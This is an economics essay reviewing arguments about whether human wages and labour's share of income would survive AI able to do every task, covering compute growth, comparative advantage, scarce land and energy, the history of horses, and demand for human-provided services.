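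Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips from five large designers and uses the chips' specified rather than actual performance. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. These errors are small compared with the thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The next table assumes that total capacity grows at that rate from March 2026 and that machines can do every task.

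| Operations a second to replace one person | How far eight billion people now exceed AI chips | Years until AI chips draw level | Years until people supply 1% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 200 times | 6 | 11 |
| 10^16 | 2,000 times | 8 | 13 |
| 10^18 | 200,000 times | 13 | 18 |

Because the growth is exponential, a thousandfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date when AI chips match people by less than eight years. The growth rate matters more. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, includes a forecast that the number of AI chips will increase tenfold to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Even then, people would have 200 times the chips' total computing power, using the middle estimate for the brain.

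Increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year would soon become very expensive. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, spending would have to rise about 68% a year to sustain 2.5-fold growth. Annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Eight years of such growth would take it above $60 trillion, around half of the world's current annual output. So either computing becomes cheaper much faster, the economy grows enormously in the meantime, or the dates in the table are too early.

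Thompson and colleagues doubt that cheaper computing will solve the problem. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The newer figure for AI chips shows that specialised designs have so far avoided this slowdown. But Thompson and colleagues had already argued that such chips face the same physical limits, because manufacturers already work at close to the scale of atoms.

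They also object to assuming that compute will keep growing, because firms build data centres only if the investment pays. Many tasks still cost far more to automate than to leave to people. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which estimates that people would remain cheaper for decades in work that machines could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If costs fall too slowly, compute may stop growing at some finite level, and the second premise fails.

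In one version of the two-task economy, one unit of compute replaces one person in either task, and people save 40% of output to build more compute. Each unit costs one unit of output to build, and a fifth of the stock wears out every year. Compute then settles at one unit per worker, where saving only just replaces what wears out. Labour receives half of all income indefinitely, even though machines can do every task. If the cost of building a unit of compute falls to 0.4 units of output, compute grows without limit, eventually by about 5% a year, and labour's share of income approaches zero. In the discussion with Fradkin, Benzell argues that once machines can do everything, the rate at which a country saves and reinvests determines how fast it grows.

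### If α keeps changing or stays infinite

The brain estimates stand in for α, but nobody knows how closely the two match. A computer can do a bookkeeper's arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the operations the bookkeeper's brain uses. Other work might take a machine more operations than the brain uses.

α also moves. Thompson and colleagues report an estimate that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. Hardware changes matter too, in ways that a count of operations misses. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the number of operations chips could perform grew only 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also takes account of memory and communication between chips. Counted in operations, the compute that this work requires therefore fell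 by more than 40%.

Restrepo allows α to fall until it reaches its final value. If it kept falling after that at the same rate in every task, the long-run wage would not change. A person would save fewer units of compute, but each unit would produce proportionately more. The labour share would fall sooner, because the same chips could replace more people. The wage would change if α fell faster in some tasks than in others. For example, if the second task in the two-task economy came to need one unit of compute instead of four, the same as the first task, the wage would fall from 0.44 back to 0.25.

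For some tasks α may never become finite, so people would keep some work that machines cannot do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what the audience pays for. They show that this need not stop growth, as long as machines master a set of tasks that can by themselves make output grow without limit. They propose this as a less demanding definition of AGI.

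If the work that only people can do were supplementary, labour's share would still go to zero, because a limited number of people would each earn a limited amount while output kept growing. If that work were a bottleneck, people would again be in the position of the worker who earns 0.98. The dispute over whether AGI shrinks people's share therefore depends much more on whether this work is essential to growth than on whether it exists.

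Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling all work doubles output. In Restrepo's model, "output" includes the value that consumers get from goods. When consumers become richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment rather than wanting twice as much of everything. They have enough of some things, and they want others only because their neighbours lack them. People may also want certain kinds of work for their own sake. Such changes in demand could make a task more or less essential as incomes rise, so today's spending is a weak guide to which work will become a bottleneck.

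Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that the labour share will fall by a very large amount within a century of AGI, but a less than 10% chance that it will drop below 1%. Benzell expects some services will always need a person by definition. Restrepo's first premise rules out such services, so the two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Market power and other scarce inputs

The model also assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns their marginal product. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This concentration makes the assumption less secure, though it doesn't prove that competition is weak.

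Market power could lower wages even when computers can do every task. Suppose the second task needs four units of compute and one company owns all the compute. In a competitive market the worker would earn 0.44, but the company only has to offer slightly more than the 0.25 the worker could make alone by doing both tasks. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might use their wealth to gain political power and change how income is divided.

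The worker's fallback of 0.25, like Restrepo's zone without AGI, requires that people can produce something with their labour alone. Benzell and Fradkin dispute this. People rebuilding the old economy would need wood, land and energy, and Benzell objects that an advanced AI economy might use these up first. Benzell adds that investors might stop buying the tools that make people productive, because building more AI would pay better. The model leaves out this second danger because compute is its only form of capital.

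Restrepo accepts that the argument about average wages fails when something else is scarce. Adding land to the two-task economy shows how badly it can fail. One unit of compute again replaces one person in either task, but production now also uses a fixed plot of land that earns 10% of all income. Output is now M^0.9 × T^0.1, where M is what the economy produced before land was added and T is the amount of land. With T set at one, the results are as follows.

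| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Landowner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 72,000 | 0.06 | 7,200 |

The wage now falls below what it would be without machines and keeps falling as compute grows. A worker who wanted to leave and produce the old way would have to rent land that has become far more valuable to the owners of compute.

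Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of things like land and energy, which would weaken the effect. And if it did not, Restrepo argues, wages and income from land together would still rise, so people as a group would be better off even if they received no income from compute. In the table, this combined income does rise, from 0.29 to about 2 with 99 units of compute. But the wage falls, so the landowner's income rises by more than the total does, and a person who owns nothing and lives by working becomes poorer.

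## Whether a positive wage is enough to live on

In Restrepo's model, people always earn something because their work frees compute for other uses. But a positive wage can still be below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive. People who expect pay to stay good after full automation often base their argument on comparative advantage.

### The comparative-advantage argument

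Both Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, and Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, accept that AI may become better than people at every task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute is limited, so an hour of AI work on one task is an hour lost to another.
2. AI's lead over people is larger in some tasks than in others.
3. Human work does not use up compute.
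4. Total output is therefore highest when people do tasks in which AI's lead is small and AI concentrates on the rest, and both sides can gain from the trade.

In Smith's example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment and an AI would produce $1,000. The human should still see the patient, because the compute the AI would use could instead produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering.

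Susskind cautions that comparative advantage guarantees people some useful work, but not enough pay to live on. Suppose that in an hour a person can make 5 meals or 1 unit of software, and an AI unit can make 50 meals or 100 units of software. An hour of human cooking frees six minutes of the AI's time, in which it can write 10 units of software. An hour of human programming would free only 36 seconds, so the person should cook.

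No employer would pay the cook more than a tenth of what an AI hour costs, because above that price the AI would do the cooking. The cook's hourly wage is therefore at most $20 if an AI hour rents for $200, and at most $0.20 if it rents for $2, even though the cook's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Charles Dillon makes the general point in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay more than some threshold.

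Smith responds to the objection that AI will become very cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on AI's most valuable uses, which keeps AI's time expensive. This works only if demand for AI's time keeps up with supply. If anyone can add another AI unit for $2 an hour, competition will push the rent towards $2 however rich the customers are.

Tabarrok also points out that labour still receives 50% to 60% of income, even though machines have taken over almost everything that workers did in 1800. Low-skilled workers' pay rose over the same period, while population growth and trade exposed them to competition from vast numbers of more capable people. In a follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok concedes that wages rose mostly because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, and not mainly because of comparative advantage.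 The historical record therefore supports an argument about technology and capital, and it comes from a period when some work always needed people.

### What a low wage can buy

A worker paid 20 cents an hour would not necessarily starve. If AI time were the only cost of a meal, a meal would cost $4 when AI rents for $200 an hour and 4 cents when it rents for $2. An hour's wage, $20 in the first case and 20 cents in the second, would buy five meals in both. The argument that cheaper goods raise real wages in this way assumes that everything workers need gets cheaper as fast as AI labour does.

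The last column of the table drops that assumption. Each meal also takes $3 worth of land and energy, which do not get cheaper.

| Rent of an AI hour | Highest hourly wage | Work needed to buy a meal if AI time is the only cost | Work needed if land and energy add $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | 12 minutes | 21 minutes |
| $20 | $2 | 12 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| $2 | $0.20 | 12 minutes | 15 hours |

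If AI costs $2 an hour, a person who worked 15 hours could buy one meal and would have nothing left for rent. Whether people can live on their wages therefore depends on what happens to the prices of things that AI cannot make more of.

### When land or energy cannot grow

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that such inputs will eventually drag wages down. The argument uses a standard production function,

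Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land, or any other input that nobody can make more of. AI systems that can do everything people do count as additional labour. The wage, which is labour's marginal product, is then a × Y/L.

Now let labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same. Output grows by n^(a+b), which equals n^(1−c). Dividing by the n-fold increase in labour shows that the wage changes by a factor of

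n^(−c).

Each worker, human or artificial, has less land to work with and so adds less to output. Technology has to improve by a factor of n^c to keep the wage the same. The land example in the previous section follows the same rule, with c = 0.1.

The wage falls slowly if land's share of income, c, is small. With a 10% share, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital only halves the wage. But this formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else, which keeps land's share constant however scarce land becomes. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share rises as the economy grows, and the wage falls by a factor of (1 − c + cn)², where c is now the starting share. The next table shows how much labour and capital must grow, without better technology, to bring a wage of ten times subsistence down to subsistence.

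| Land's share of income at the start | Growth needed if the elasticity is 1 | Growth needed if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^20-fold | 44-fold |
| 10% | 10 billion-fold | 23-fold |
| 30% | 2,200-fold | 8-fold |

In an essay on full automation and wages, Philip Trammell points out that natural resources now earn a small share of income, and concludes that they hold production back only weakly as long as the economy stays near its present state. The table shows that if land and energy are hard to replace, their small share today gives little protection once the economy moves far from that state.

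In an economy of people alone, subsistence sets a floor under wages. When pay falls below it, people die or have fewer children, and wages recover as labour becomes scarce. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor. Firms would keep adding AI workers as long as each one produced enough to cover its running costs, mostly energy, which could be less than a person needs to live on. The owners of computers would also bid for land that could grow food, so food prices could rise while wages fell.

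Wages could also fall much sooner, because AI workers can multiply as fast as computer hardware, while factories and railways take longer to build. If capital earned a third of income and stayed fixed while the labour supply grew tenfold, the wage would fall by more than half, then recover as capital caught up. Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) reports on a model with a similar imbalance, in which AI gets cheaper much faster than physical capital. In that model, machines take over intellectual work first and push people into physical work. Wages rise and then fall in the main simulation, although in theory the effect on wages could be positive or negative.

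Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These are personal estimates, not results of the model, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and distrust of AI managers. Barnett is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, public transfers or charity.

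### What could keep wages up

Smith's case depends on compute staying scarce for reasons that do not affect people. Smith stressed this condition in a new introduction when reposting the essay on the blog Noahpinion two years later. Energy does not meet it, because people need energy too. If energy were the only limit on compute, the owners of AI could outbid people for fuel and food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. On this point Smith and Barnett agree more than their essays' titles suggest.

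Smith argues that compute will stay scarce, citing Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a newer factory also produces far more computing power, so its cost is weak evidence about the price of compute. If compute rents fell in line with the 49% yearly growth in computing power per dollar that Epoch AI estimates, an AI hour that cost $200 would cost $2 within twelve years.

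Another reply is that technology lets the same land produce more, as it has before. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo predicted that population growth would hold wages at subsistence while landowners grew rich. Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, shows that he was wrong about England. The rent of an acre of farmland today buys about as much as it did in the 1760s, while labour's share of national income has risen from about 63% to 75%. The gains did not go to owners of capital either, because people could keep building more capital. Each 1% improvement in efficiency has raised wages by about 1.3%.

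For this to happen again, improvements in technology must more than offset the effect of a growing number of workers. In Barnett's formula, with land earning 10% of income and labour and capital growing 20% a year, technology has to improve by about 1.8% a year just to keep wages level. Falling birth rates helped England by slowing the growth of its workforce, but nothing similar would slow the growth in AI workers. Clark also warns that growth is not guaranteed to keep benefiting unskilled workers as much.

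Barnett replies that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument about the distant future, but it does little to support a forecast for 2045. The danger this century comes from AI multiplying faster than everything else, and Barnett accepts that innovation may offset that for many years.

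The technology must also make workers more productive. Tabarrok expects AI to do this, as tractors did for farmers. Trammell describes an economy with two ways of producing, one that uses only capital and one that combines capital with people. When the capital-only method improves, investors move money out of tools for people until both methods earn the same return, and the wage falls. If capital earns a third of the income from the method that uses people, technology that helps workers must improve half as fast as the capital-only method to hold the wage steady, or by 5% a year if the capital-only method improves by 10%. In this case, wages can fall even without a fixed supply of land.

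Trammell also doubts that theory can predict how low wages would go. Korinek and Suh's simulations show wages settling at a low level after full automation, but Trammell objects that this level follows from an arbitrary choice about which part of the formula to hold constant. Other choices fit today's economy equally well and could produce any wage level.

### Caselli and Manning's result

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove that better technology raises the average real wage as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. Even without this condition, at least one type of worker must gain, and every type gains if workers can move freely between occupations.

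Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the central idea to a 1965 book by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Suppose one unit of output takes a hours of labour and b units of capital. Competition then ensures that

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1,

where w is the wage and r is the interest rate. If a and b are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10%, the wage is 0.90. Now somebody invents a method that takes only 0.3 hours of labour but 0.6 units of capital. At the old wage it costs 0.93 to make something worth 1, so firms adopt it and compete for workers until the wage reaches 1.13. Savers supply as much capital as firms want at 10%, so the whole gain goes to labour, the only input that nobody can produce more of.

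The result requires constant returns to scale, competitive markets, a stable interest rate, and labour as the only fixed input. Full automation makes these assumptions harder to satisfy. Suppose machines can make the same product from 0.8 units of capital and no labour. At 10% interest this costs 0.88, and because the method uses no labour, no wage can rise to absorb the profit. Firms borrow to build more machines until the interest rate reaches 25%. At that rate, workers using the newer method earn only 0.83, less than they did before either invention.

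Simon recognised that a shortage of capital could lower wages in this way. In a comment on the Digitopoly article, the economist Ben Moll says that a project with Restrepo and Lukasz Rachel overturns the result by modelling capital as harder to supply. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why new technology should raise interest rates, but they acknowledge that their result can fail in two other ways. If robots came to depend on a scarce mineral, its owners might take the gains. If robots were identical to people, labour would no longer be a fixed input, and in the long run both wages and prices would fall to zero. They call this an economy of total abundance, but they do not model how an economy would get there. Their result is therefore a good reason to doubt that partial automation will make workers poorer on average, but it does not show what happens when machines can do everything.

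### The comparison with horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whom machines left without a living, but like people, they had come through many earlier waves of technology. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how English canals let one horse pull about 50 times as much cargo as it could on a road, and how railways put long-distance coaches out of business. Total demand for horses still held up or grew, because cheaper transport meant more goods to move, and horses were needed to take them to and from the station.

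Engines replaced most working horses in the United States. The number of horses and mules there grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but had fallen to about three million by 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*. In a passage that Greenspun quotes in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (2008), Clark writes that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

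Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example in which, in a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul a ton five miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul a ton fifty miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up five miles of hauling for each acre and the tractor gives up ten. Each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul a ton ten miles. If the profit on that hauling is less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better to get rid of the horse.

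Cheaper feed did not save horses either. The economist Brad DeLong notes in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that the standard argument about falling prices applies equally to horses' oats. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But a horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and Smith adds that stables took up expensive city land. These costs played the same role as the $3 of land and energy in the price of a meal.

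Tabarrok argues that people are safer than horses were because AI is a less exact substitute for them. In his account, engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. The history of tractors weakens this contrast. Early tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Horses kept an advantage in some tasks for decades, until better tractors took over those tasks as well.

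A more convincing difference between people and horses is that people can learn new kinds of jobs, as they have repeatedly done, while a horse cannot learn to drive a tractor. In the meals example, a programmer who learns to cook can earn up to $20 an hour instead of $2. But retraining only moves a person to the task where AI's lead is smallest. It does not raise the cost of renting an AI for an hour, and machines that can do every task can also learn new ones.

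People also differ from horses in how their numbers respond to demand for their work. Simon observed that breeders stopped producing horses when demand fell, so the supply shrank along with the work. The human population does not adjust in that way, so a fall in demand would lower pay or raise unemployment instead.

Ownership and political rights can also help people support themselves. People can own the machines that replace them and live on the profits, and they can spend those profits on one another's services. They can vote for minimum wages, limits on automation or a share of the machines' income, and they can revolt if governments ignore them. None of this raises what an hour of human work adds to output, but it can determine whether someone whose work adds little goes hungry. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society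 has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth, so people in that half would depend mainly on their political power.

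## Work that people want done by people

Wages would be safer if customers insisted on a person even when a machine could do the job just as well. For example, robots might one day play a concert exactly as an orchestra does, but someone who came to hear people play would not get what they paid for. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell calls a good or service human-intrinsic if it is worth more, or only counts as the real thing, because a person provides it.

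### Why customers might want a person

Customers can have at least four reasons to prefer a person, and better machines would affect each one differently.

- The person may be part of the product, as in a concert or a chess final. Machines can then compete only by offering a different product that people like more.
- The person may signal status or care. A hand-stitched suit shows that its owner could afford a tailor's time, and a hospital visit shows that a friend gave up an afternoon. Better machines do not weaken these signals, because human time stays scarce, although a beach house can also signal status.
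- Customers may trust a person more to do the job well or keep a secret. Evidence that machines are more reliable could remove this reason.
- A person may simply be what customers are used to. This reason should fade as they try the machine.

Any preference for human couriers seems to come merely from familiarity. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 241,517 choices between human couriers and robots at the delivery stations of the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers were about 11% more likely to choose a robot when the contents were private, and also favoured robots for valuable parcels. They slightly favoured people in bad weather. These choices suggest that customers care more about the parcel than about who delivers it.

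The next table applies the four reasons to services that people often expect to stay human.

| Service | Part of the product | Signal of status or care | Trust | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Being understood by someone who has feelings too | An hour of a professional's full attention | Confidentiality and sound advice | Talking to a person in a room |
| Teaching | A role model whose approval means something | A private tutor | Correct explanations and fair marks | An adult at the front of the class |
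| Childcare | A lasting bond with one adult | Time that an adult gives the child | Safety | Leaving the child with a neighbour |
| Worship | A preacher who shares the faith | A priest who sits with the dying | Sound teaching | The customary service |
| Sport | The players' effort and nerves | A famous player as a private coach | A referee's decisions | Human line judges |

The case for keeping people is strongest in sport, where fans pay to watch human players struggle. That reason doesn't apply to referees, from whom fans mostly want correct decisions. Childcare and teaching depend more on trust. Parents want their child to be safe and to learn, and many could come to trust a machine with a better record, though it might not replace the child's bond with a particular adult.

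All four reasons apply to therapy. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, Australian adults preferred professionals for trustworthiness and emotional support, but strongly preferred AI for cost and ease of access. The source of a reply also matters, apart from its wording. In an experiment described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI wrote every reply, but participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic. In another experiment, described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI replies made people feel better supported than human replies did, but this advantage disappeared when recipients believed that an AI had written them. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard by both, so the human source mattered to them about as much as the AI's better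 wording.

People seem to accept religious advice from machines more readily than preaching. Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Japan, has a robot preacher called Mindar. Researchers who surveyed departing visitors report in Scientific American that people found the robot less credible than the monks. Of those who had watched it, 68% donated to the temple, compared with 80% of those who had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the researchers replicated the finding when they randomly assigned Taoists to a human or a robot preacher. Yet *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) notes that people confess moral failings to chatbots and consult them on religious teaching, despite warnings from the Vatican and Pope Leo XIV.

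### How a mild preference could raise labour's share

Human-intrinsic work might seem too small a part of life to support an economy. Trammell shows that it could still earn nearly all income. In the example, people enjoy machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, and their satisfaction, or utility, is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services at most one, so people could live well without any human services.

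Now let the number of machine goods per person grow while human services stay at L = 1, because there is only so much that people can do for one another. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the utility of one more unit, which is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−1, or 0.37, for human services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending, so labour's share of income is

e^−1 / (10K × e^−K + e^−1).

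| Machine goods per person | Utility of one more machine good | Utility of one more human service | Machine goods that one human service costs | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 810 | 99% |

When people have ten machine goods each, they already have almost everything that machines can give them, so another machine good is nearly worthless, while another human service is worth as much as before. People therefore spend almost all their income on one another's services, even though losing all those services would reduce their utility by only 6%.

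A mild preference for human services is enough to give labour a large share of income, because prices depend on the value of one more unit rather than on the total benefit, which can be small. If people cared only a tenth as much about these services, labour would still receive 89% of income in the last row. The result requires the value of another machine good to fall by more than half whenever the quantity doubles. If that value fell by exactly half, labour's share would stay the same, and if it fell by less, the share would shrink.

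Human services are also a luxury in this example. With five machine goods per person, a person with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them.

Trammell argues that standard growth models understate the possibility that demand for human services will keep labour's share of income high, because they treat consumer goods and new machines as a single kind of output. In these models, labour keeps a high share only if building machines also requires people. But if machines can build more machines while customers still want human services, labour can be scarce in consumer services without slowing the growth of capital.

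A high labour share could still leave most workers with very little. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could keep labour's share up while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. If ten stars among 1,000 workers earned 19% of all income and the other 990 shared 1%, labour's share would be 20%, but each star would earn almost 1,900 times as much as the average for the others. Income can concentrate this way more easily in music and sport, where broadcasting lets one performer reach millions of people, than in childcare.

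### Whether computing can replace the human touch

In the example, machines cannot supply the human service at any price. Restrepo assumes that they can, given enough compute. To defend this, he imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the client perfectly, is always available and never gets tired. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, and whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

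Trammell's result would change if a finite number of machine goods could replace a human service. Suppose that 100 machine goods can replace one service. The service can then never cost more than 100 machine goods, and once its price reaches that limit, labour's share is 100/(100 + K), where K is the number of machine goods per person. The share is 91% when K is 10, 50% when K is 100 and 1% when K is 10,000. Labour's share can therefore rise above 90% and then fall to near zero as K grows. This is why Restrepo can treat hospitality and crafts as supplementary work, whose pay has a ceiling, while in Trammell's example pay rises without limit.

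Restrepo's medical example is persuasive where customers mainly want a result, but even there, not all patients reason as he expects yet. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, patients preparing for surgery said they would rather get information from a human doctor than better information from an AI without a doctor. Their consultation did not change this preference, whether or not it involved ChatGPT. But the choice was hypothetical, and patients might answer differently if they could die from the worse information.

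The medical example hardly applies where the person is part of the product. More compute could produce a contest more exciting than a football match, but it would still not be a match between people. Automated entertainment could replace football only if the audience came to prefer something else.

### Why labour's share might fall anyway

Trammell expects labour's share to approach zero even if some goods stay human-intrinsic, partly because other things will stay scarce too, including natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and products under patent. In the United States, mining alone makes up 1.2% of output. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of output. Either human work or these other scarce things could in principle come to dominate the economy, so scarcity alone does not guarantee labour a large share.

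Some machine-made goods could also keep their value after they become abundant. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but neither can safely cut back. The same is true of marketing, cybersecurity and military equipment. If the value of an additional unit of equipment halves whenever the total supply doubles, equipment's share of spending stays constant. If the largest army is sure to win, military spending can take a growing share indefinitely.

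People may also never have enough of certain things, such as extra years of life or the means to help others. Trammell gives the example of a rich utilitarian who uses machines to create happy artificial minds and values each additional one as much as the last. In theory, one such person could eventually push capital's share of income towards 100%.

A third argument is that human services take up the customer's time. Let L now be the fraction of time that a person spends on human services, and let N measure the quality of what machines offer. Trammell writes utility as

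u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L.

Time with human services yields 1, while time with machine-made entertainment yields N(1 − e^−K). Once N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, people choose no human services, even free ones. Trammell observes that people already spend far more in total on films than on live theatre, and that many passengers prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver.

This is a strong argument about entertainment, but it does not apply equally to all human services. Childcare frees up parents' time, so better machine entertainment could make them want more childcare. Parents would then need some other reason to choose a human carer over a machine.

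Perhaps the most important objection is that the range of machine goods is not fixed. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra income on songs. But inventors created cars, telephones and many other things that no number of horses could replace. Such inventions kept raising the ceiling, set at 10 in the utility formula, and AI that can do research could raise it faster.

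Coca-Cola shows how new products can make an established one less valuable. Its original drink had over half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 and now has less than a fifth, even though no other company can make it. Other firms invented drinks that some customers liked as much or more. Trammell sees no general reason why having a human provider should protect a service better than a famous name protects a drink, but concedes that human services may be an exception. Audiences still spend more to watch people play chess than to watch computers, which play better.

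### Imas's case for relational work

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic about jobs. He accepts that labour's share may fall, but expects people to keep a substantial part of the economy in what he calls the relational sector, where customers value the human element. This sector includes nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy, hospitality and the arts. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

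As people became richer, their spending moved from food to factory goods and later to services. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, real incomes will rise, and Imas expects spending to shift again, towards relational work.

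American spending in 2022 fits this pattern. Overall, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) also finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

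These figures do not show how much customers value having a person do the work. A rich family may pay for a private tutor because it wants a human teacher or because no machine yet teaches as well. In the second case, the spending could move to machines as they improve.

Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested the motive more directly in experiments. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. But this shows a taste for exclusive things, which need not involve human work, since a machine could also make only one copy of something.

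In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, participants bid for physical art prints with different descriptions of how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work seem reproducible even when only one copy exists. The finding supports a premium for human art, although AI-made prints also gained value from being unique.

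Imas points out that the broader relational sector, which includes care, education, hospitality and similar work, already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. The argument might apply to all of these jobs, but they include tasks that customers would gladly leave to machines, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the jobs would survive.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to a richer future. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to people finding new things to buy. Hubmer's work also supports this objection, since the American labour share has fallen even though richer households favour labour-intensive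 goods. Trammell reads that work as showing that new uses for capital have outweighed this preference in recent decades.

The two economists are partly discussing different kinds of work. Performers are a small group, while teachers and nurses are a large one whose work has so far been hard to automate. We therefore cannot predict what will happen to teaching or nursing from the history of performance. Nor can we predict it from the growth of those services, because until now customers have had little choice but to hire people.

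### What people actually pay for

People often say they would pay more for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would for creative works. Experiments with real money support these claims less.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first half of a short story by OpenAI's GPT-4. Half believed that the author Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew that an AI had. The researchers then asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Those who knew an AI had written the story rated it noticeably lower but offered about as much money and work. This was true even among the more than one-third of participants who said they would pay more for human writing. But participants already wanted to know how the story ended when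 they made their offers, so the result may not apply to choosing a book in a shop.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested both the label and the quality of the work. Amateurs and creative professionals designed computer games by giving three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, another AI system gave the same agent a single instruction and could not test the game. Other participants then bid money to play the finished games for at least a minute.

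Three studies involved 1,025 people in total. In the first, bids averaged 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games by amateur designers. Professionals' games also attracted lower bids than the AI's. Before seeing what the AI could do, the amateurs had predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

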